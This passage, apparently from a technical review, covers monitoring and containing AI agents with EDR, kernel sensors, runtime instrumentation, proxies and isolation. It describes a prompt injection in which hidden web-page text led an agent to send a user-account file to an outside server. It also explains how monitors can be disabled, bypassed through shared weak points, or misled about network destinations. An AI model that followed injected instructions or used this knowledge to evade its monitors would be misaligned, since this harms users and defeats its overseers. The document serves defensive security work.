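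Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, examine what this means for a company trying to find agents that employees have installed without approval. They divide what a sensor can observe about a program into behavior and identity. Behavior covers the tree of processes and the number and timing of connections. Identity covers names, such as the program's publisher or the service at the other end of a connection. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if their behavior is the same but their identities differ, such as a script that sends requests to an AI model and an otherwise identical script that sends them to a software catalog.

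A detector *f* that uses only behavior must give twins the same verdict, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If only one of them is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm on the other. Canale and Soulis rightly call this trivial, but it means that no cleverer rule using the same observations can separate the two.

The researchers tested the idea on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't themselves agents, and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection to a real AI service open and repeatedly sent a harmless command to a shell. Three of the benign workloads closely matched these agents, five were common developer tasks, and the ninth was designed to trigger a false alarm in the researchers' own detector. They ran everything five times and used the majority result.

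Two of the detectors used behavior alone. One flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants, and the other applied the same rule to every program. A third detector searched for the names of known AI programs. The researchers' own system, Agent Detector, combines behavior with the identity of the remote service and with traces of installed software and settings.

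| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Twins flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of interpreters | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth false alarm from each behavioral rule was a routine software package installation. On the workstation itself, the broader rule also flagged a real coding agent, a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

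Agent Detector's perfect score probably overstates how well it detects agents. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing earlier versions fail on some of the same cases, and two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of five runs. With so few cases, the true detection rate for agents like these could be as low as 74%. The researchers say the test is too small to rank detectors.

Timing also limits Agent Detector, which normally scans a computer once an hour but in the test scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Many AI providers share their network addresses with unrelated services, so the detector identifies the provider from Windows's temporary list of recently looked-up names. Entries in that list lasted one to five minutes. An agent that holds one connection open for an hour will therefore usually escape an hourly scan, unless its provider has its own addresses. In a separate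 trial, an agent that connected intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 scans. The detector also missed an agent that had finished before the scan and one inside a virtual machine.

Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules, so their study doesn't show that behavior is useless for telling agents from other software. They acknowledge that richer measurements might work, such as the timing of a model's replies and the commands that follow. Continuous monitoring, which EDR products already do, would also catch short-lived agents that an hourly scan misses.

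Agent Detector finds agents but does not try to judge whether they are misbehaving. The twin argument applies to that judgment too. Suppose an agent uploads a file because its user asked for it, and later uploads the same file to the same place because of instructions on a web page. The program, the service and the behavior are identical, so even a detector that can identify every program and service must treat the two uploads alike. The uploads differ only in the request behind them, which is why Uber's ADR collects prompts.

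### What endpoint vendors say their products miss

In autumn 2026, security companies began to make the stronger claim that conventional EDR can't see agents at all. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, said of agents' actions that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). One week earlier, SentinelOne had unveiled a product for monitoring agents. It connects the user's prompt with the actions that follow, using technology from a company SentinelOne had bought.

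The claim is wrong if taken literally. An agent's shell commands start processes and open files as a human user's do, and kernel sensors such as Sysdig's record them. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can also identify named agents from their running processes. Corde's own product relies on SentinelOne's existing EDR sensor for the file and system activity that network gateways miss.

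CrowdStrike's evidence supports the same conclusion, although the company used it to sell a new product. In September, Sentonas introduced Falcon Guardian with the story of a large customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 active on its computers. Columbus reports that the discovery feature was already running in CrowdStrike's existing sensor. The sensor could evidently observe the agents before anyone turned on the analysis that recognized them. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret because CrowdStrike wouldn't say how many of the other 17,700 were unauthorized tools that employees had brought in.

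The two companies also emphasize opposite blind spots. Corde said endpoint products miss what happens inside the agent's platform. CrowdStrike staged a demonstration in which a malicious plugin stole passwords without manipulating the model, so a monitor that read only prompts would have missed it. Both points are sound, and both companies sell a combination of the two kinds of monitoring. A narrower version of Corde's claim is well supported, which is that an EDR product often can't tell whether anyone asked for an action without seeing the prompt.

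A buyer can test that claim without relying on either vendor by giving an agent a harmless task and checking which of its actions the existing product recorded. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief of the penetration-testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that companies should start by identifying their agents and working out what each is permitted to do. Obadiaru, whose firm is independent of the vendors in the story, said of this problem, "There's not a tool you can deploy."

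## Combining the layers and putting sensors out of the agent's reach

An operator needs both the agent's prompts and a kernel sensor's record of what its programs did to check whether anyone asked for those actions. Combining the two means matching passages in a conversation with the system calls that follow them. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, does this on Linux without changes to the agent program.

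### How AgentSight links a reply to its effects

AgentSight copies the agent's prompts and the model's replies at the encryption library. Models send replies in small pieces, so a program outside the kernel puts them back together. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections in the agent's process tree.

The outside program then links these events to the model's replies, using three clues:

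- **Lineage:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model receives the assembled trace and instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

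Together, the clues are strong evidence of cause but not proof, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in saying they "definitively establish causal relationships". Lineage connects an event to the agent but not to a particular reply. A test suite that is still running after ten minutes is far outside the time window, and timing can't separate commands that the agent started together. Bao and colleagues point out that similar text is only approximate evidence that two events concern the same file. Lineage and timing both miss a job that the agent schedules for the next day.

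Monitoring slows the agent only a little. In three runs of each task, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues ran similar tasks five times each on another machine and measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Small differences between these figures mean little, because a reduced version of their own monitor appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster.

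### One attack in three records

In AgentSight's prompt injection trial, an agent was building a project when hidden instructions on a web page led it to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. The second model, given the merged trace of 37 events, flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

AgentSight had no gate at the command layer. The table shows what a sensor at each layer would probably have recorded, based on Zheng and colleagues' description of the attack.

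| Layer | What the sensor would record | What it would conclude alone |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A command that sends a file to a web address, presented as a build step | Possibly suspicious, if a rule covers that file, program or address |
| Runtime | The developer's request, the web page's hidden text, the agent's tool call and the tool's output | The upload has nothing to do with the request, but the tool call doesn't prove that the file left |
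| Kernel | A shell started by the agent, a read of the account file and a connection to an outside address | Probably nothing unusual |

The kernel sensor provides the best evidence of the theft, but it is the least useful for raising an alarm because many ordinary Linux programs open the account file to turn user numbers into names, and builds often contact outside servers. The runtime sensor records enough information to identify the attack, and the kernel record then shows which process read the file and where it connected.

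This trial shows that the method can work, but case studies don't provide a detection rate. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%. Zheng and colleagues' other two cases, an agent stuck in a loop and six agents interfering with each other, weren't attacks. The study also had no set of harmless sessions for estimating false alarms. The second model may be vulnerable too, since a trace of an injection can include the text that misled the first model.

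### When the records disagree

In the AgentSight trial, the agent asked for an upload, and the upload happened. A monitor that only compared tool calls with system calls would have found nothing wrong, because the mismatch was between the upload and the developer's request.

If the attacker had instead hidden the upload in the project's build script, the agent would have requested an ordinary build, and its conversation might never have mentioned the account file or the server. A kernel sensor would still have recorded the file read and the connection, and the signal would be that nothing in the conversation explained them.

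The opposite mismatch, where the agent program logs a shell command but the kernel sensor records no new process, means that either the log is wrong or the sensor has stopped working. Checking for this mismatch helps with the problem AMSI had, where a disabled check looked the same as an idle script engine. The comparison has to allow for tools that run inside the agent program and never start a process.

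Most mismatches are harmless. Kashyap and colleagues note that a test suite reads hundreds of files the user never names. Their system, Argus, therefore holds only actions that could affect something outside the agent's own work, such as sending data, changing files outside the project or deleting files that existed before the session.

Argus compares these actions with permissions derived from the user's request. A language model lists the files and sites that the request names and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any entry whose name doesn't appear word for word in the request. For example, "Summarize report.txt" gives permission only to read the report. If the agent tries to delete it, the kernel holds the deletion while another model call judges whether the task requires it.

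An attacker could write an injection that looks like the user's request. To prevent this, Argus accepts text as the user's only if it matches input that reached the agent through a channel Argus monitors in the kernel, such as the terminal. Nothing the agent reads or writes later can add a permission.

When Argus rejects an action, it kills the command responsible and lets the agent continue. It ends the session after ten such interventions. Agents' task completion rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower with Argus.

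Including attempts to disable the monitor, 61.1% of attacks on GPT-5.1 failed under Argus, compared with 54.8% under CaMeL, which restricts an agent's tool calls before they run. CaMeL also reduced task completion to 77.0%, compared with 98.2% under Argus. The systems differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much linking the user's request to kernel events helps.

### The four architectures in AARM

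*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for any system that checks an agent's actions before they run. It divides actions by how much context is needed to judge them. Some, such as deleting a production database, are always forbidden, while others depend on context. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and send email, but an email to an outside address just after it has read those records may be a leak. Deleting database records looks dangerous unless the context shows that the user asked the agent to clear out test data. If there is too little context to decide, the system has to postpone the action.

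Errico describes four places to put such a system.

| Architecture | What the customer must control | Context available | Errico's rating of resistance to bypass | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The network | Tool calls and results, plus the user's request if the agent passes it on | High | Shell commands, local files and direct connections |
| Instrumentation in the agent program | The agent's code | The whole conversation | Medium | Tools called through other code |
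| Kernel monitor | The machine | None | Very high | The purpose of an action |
| Hook provided by the agent's vendor | Only the rules | Whatever the vendor supplies | Depends on the vendor | Vendors that offer no hook |

The ratings are Errico's judgments, not test results. The gateway's "high" rating applies only to tools whose calls the network forces through the gateway, so the rating is much less reassuring for a coding agent with a shell.

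Errico concludes that a kernel monitor can't meet the specification alone. It can block a forbidden file or address, but it can't judge actions that depend on context, so it needs another component that can. Argus and AgentSight support this conclusion because, although both use eBPF, each collects prompts through a runtime sensor.

For gradual drift, Errico suggests measuring how far each action has moved from the original request. A model turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the distance is

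*d* = 1 − cos(request, action)

where the cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. In Errico's example, an agent preparing for a client meeting follows one plausible lead after another until it opens confidential strategy documents. The measure might flag that last step, but it could also flag a routine command whose text looks nothing like the request. Errico gives no universal threshold and tells operators to calibrate their own.

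Hosted agents are the hardest case because a customer who uses ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot on the vendor's machines doesn't control the network, the code or the kernel. The customer can check actions beforehand only if the vendor provides a hook. Errico requires the hook to run before the tool does, wait for the customer's decision, and offer a setting that blocks the action if the customer's service doesn't answer. The customer still has to trust the vendor to call the hook every time.

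If there is no hook, Errico advises customers to put checks on the tools they own, such as an internal database that the agent queries. These checks cover only those tools. If there is a hook, customers can use the tools' logs to check the vendor, because a database query with no matching hook call reveals a gap in the hook's coverage.

AARM is still young. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the company Vanta contributed the specification to the alliance's AI security foundation in April 2026. Errico continues to lead the work.

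Microsoft has its own version of eBPF for Windows, so one remark in the specification is out of date. Errico advises against the kernel architecture on Windows because eBPF is "not available without WSL2", a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Microsoft's *Towards debuggability and secure deployments of eBPF programs on Windows* (2022) describes loading eBPF programs as signed Windows drivers. Its *eBPF for Windows* still calls the project a "work-in-progress", though the project already offers a number of hooks.

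The remark's practical warning still partly holds, since Argus can't yet run on the Windows version. WSL2 wouldn't solve the problem, because a sensor in its Linux kernel covers Linux programs, not the Windows programs beside them. An operator on Windows can use the kernel callbacks and event tracing that EDR products rely on.

### When two sensors fail together

Errico recommends several layers so that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. For sensors A and B,

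P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose sensors A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so 1% of all attacks get past both. A shared weakness raises that figure, as the table shows for 1,000 attacks.

| Why the sensors miss attacks | Missed by each | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated causes | 100 | 10 |
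| A shared cause for half of each sensor's misses | 100 | About 53 |
| A shared cause for all of them | 100 | 100 |
| An off-switch that the attacker can always reach | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If all the misses have the same cause, such as a crash in a program that both sensors need, the second sensor adds nothing. A shared off-switch that the attacker can reach is worse, because the attacker can turn off both sensors and the original 10% miss rate no longer applies.

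AgentSight has a shared component of this kind, a program outside the kernel that handles both the prompts and the kernel events it captures. Stopping that program cuts off both records, so they are useful for explaining an action but aren't independent protection against tampering. Kernel sensors such as Agent-Warden also depend on the agent not having gained kernel privileges.

Sensors on separate machines can still miss the same actions. Most of the denylists that Chen and Lin studied were incomplete, and a second list written in the same way would probably omit many of the same commands. A command gate and a tool-call log both depend on what the agent declares, so neither will record what happens inside a script. Two monitors that use the same language model may both fail to flag the same false explanation.

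In one of Errico's deployment examples, a single policy engine makes the decisions for every architecture. This keeps the rules consistent, but an error in the engine affects every layer, and Errico acknowledges that anyone who compromises it undermines all the guarantees.

Sensors can also do better than the 1% calculation suggests if they are good at different things. In the APTInvestBench study, records from the computers were insufficient for 14.7% of attack actions, and network records were insufficient for 62.7%. If these gaps had been unrelated, the combined records would have been insufficient for about 9.2% of the actions. They were insufficient for only 2.7%, because the network records often covered what the computers' records lacked.

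The gain also depends on acting on an alarm from either sensor, which increases false alarms. If each sensor independently flags 1% of harmless sessions, the pair flags 1.99%. Requiring alarms from both reduces this to 0.01%, but the pair then misses 19% of attacks.

An operator can estimate how often two sensors miss the same attack by running the same test attacks against both and counting the ones that neither caught. Multiplying the two vendors' miss rates is unreliable because attackers don't choose their methods at random, and one who knows both products will look for an attack that both miss. The operator can also switch off one sensor to check whether the other keeps reporting.

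### Separating the agent from its monitors

The simplest way to protect a sensor is to give the agent its own user account. The operating system's permission checks can then keep the agent from reading the developer's private keys or changing records that belong to another account. Kernel events are also easier to attribute to the agent, because they carry its user ID. A job the agent schedules under its own account normally runs under that account, even though it falls outside the agent's process tree.

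Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares four stronger boundaries. A sandbox restricts which files and sites a program can reach. A container gives the agent its own view of the files, processes and network. gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, outside the kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

The last column of the table isn't in Anthropic's guide, but it follows from how each boundary works.

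| Boundary | Anthropic's rating of its strength | Effect on speed | What a sensor in the host's kernel records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Good | Very low | The agent's system calls |
| Container | Depends on the setup | Low | The agent's system calls |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Mostly gVisor's own system calls |
| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Activity of the virtual machine software |

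Stronger isolation makes the host's kernel sensor less useful. Programs in a sandbox or container share the host's kernel, so the sensor can record what they do, but a flaw in that kernel might let them escape. A virtual machine reduces the risk of escape but hides the agent's system calls from the host. To record those calls, an operator has to put a sensor in the virtual machine's own kernel and send its output outside the virtual machine.

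These boundaries protect the rest of the computer from the agent, but they don't protect sensors in the agent program. In all four of Anthropic's arrangements, Claude Code runs inside the boundary along with its hooks and session files.

A proxy outside the boundary, which receives the agent's network requests and forwards the ones it allows, can make a safer record. Claude Code has a setting that sends its model requests to a proxy in readable form, so the proxy can log prompts and replies without a probe on the encryption library. The proxy can also add the access key for the model, so the agent never has it. If the boundary blocks every other route to the network, even an altered agent program can't reach the model without passing through the proxy that keeps the log.

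Separation would probably have stopped the theft in the AgentSight trial, even if no one had recognized the injection. If the agent had run in a container that could reach the network only through a proxy with a list of approved servers, the upload would have failed unless the attacker's server was on that list. The account file in the container would also normally have been the container's own, not the host's.

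An agent restricted to a list of approved sites can still send data to any site on the list, including one where an attacker has an account. Anthropic's sandbox approves connections by the site name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more but takes more work to run.

Records should also leave the machine quickly. Errico recommends sending them to a security system within seconds, whereas Uber's ADR collects them once an hour. Errico also recommends a log in which each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry invalidates the hashes in all later ones.

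A hash chain makes tampering detectable only if part of the chain is out of reach. Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it, but the result won't match a recent hash stored on another machine. The chain also can't reveal an action that no sensor recorded. For that, investigators need a second source, such as the proxy's log of requests.

### Privacy, storage and upkeep

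Joining the layers means collecting decrypted conversations, which may contain source code, customer data and passwords. Argus reduces the exposure somewhat by discarding the agent's standing instructions and the access keys sent with each request. A decrypting proxy may collect much more, because it can read traffic to every site the agent's programs use. If a developer works in the same environment, the proxy could also record the developer's browsing.

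Storage needs grow quickly. Zheng and colleagues recorded six agents working on one project and still had 3,153 events after merging. Errico requires every action to have a signed receipt that includes the context accumulated up to that point. If each receipt held its own action and a full copy of the earlier ones, a session of 1,000 actions would need 500,500 entries (1 + 2 + … + 1,000). Having each receipt point to a shared log avoids this copying. Errico also suggests summarizing long sessions, although a summary may leave out the detail that would have made a later action look suspicious.

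Isolation slows some work far more than monitoring does. According to Anthropic, gVisor has almost no effect on pure calculation but makes simple system calls take about twice as long. Work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long. This matters for coding agents because builds and tests open many files. Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, so starting a new machine for each task is practical.

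These sensors and controls also need maintenance. A decrypting proxy needs a certificate that the agent's programs trust, and some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Instrumentation in an agent program may need updating whenever the program changes, and lists of approved sites need revising as projects add new services.

The monitoring system itself becomes a target. A proxy that supplies every agent's credentials keeps those credentials away from the agents, but anyone who breaks into the proxy may get all the credentials at once.
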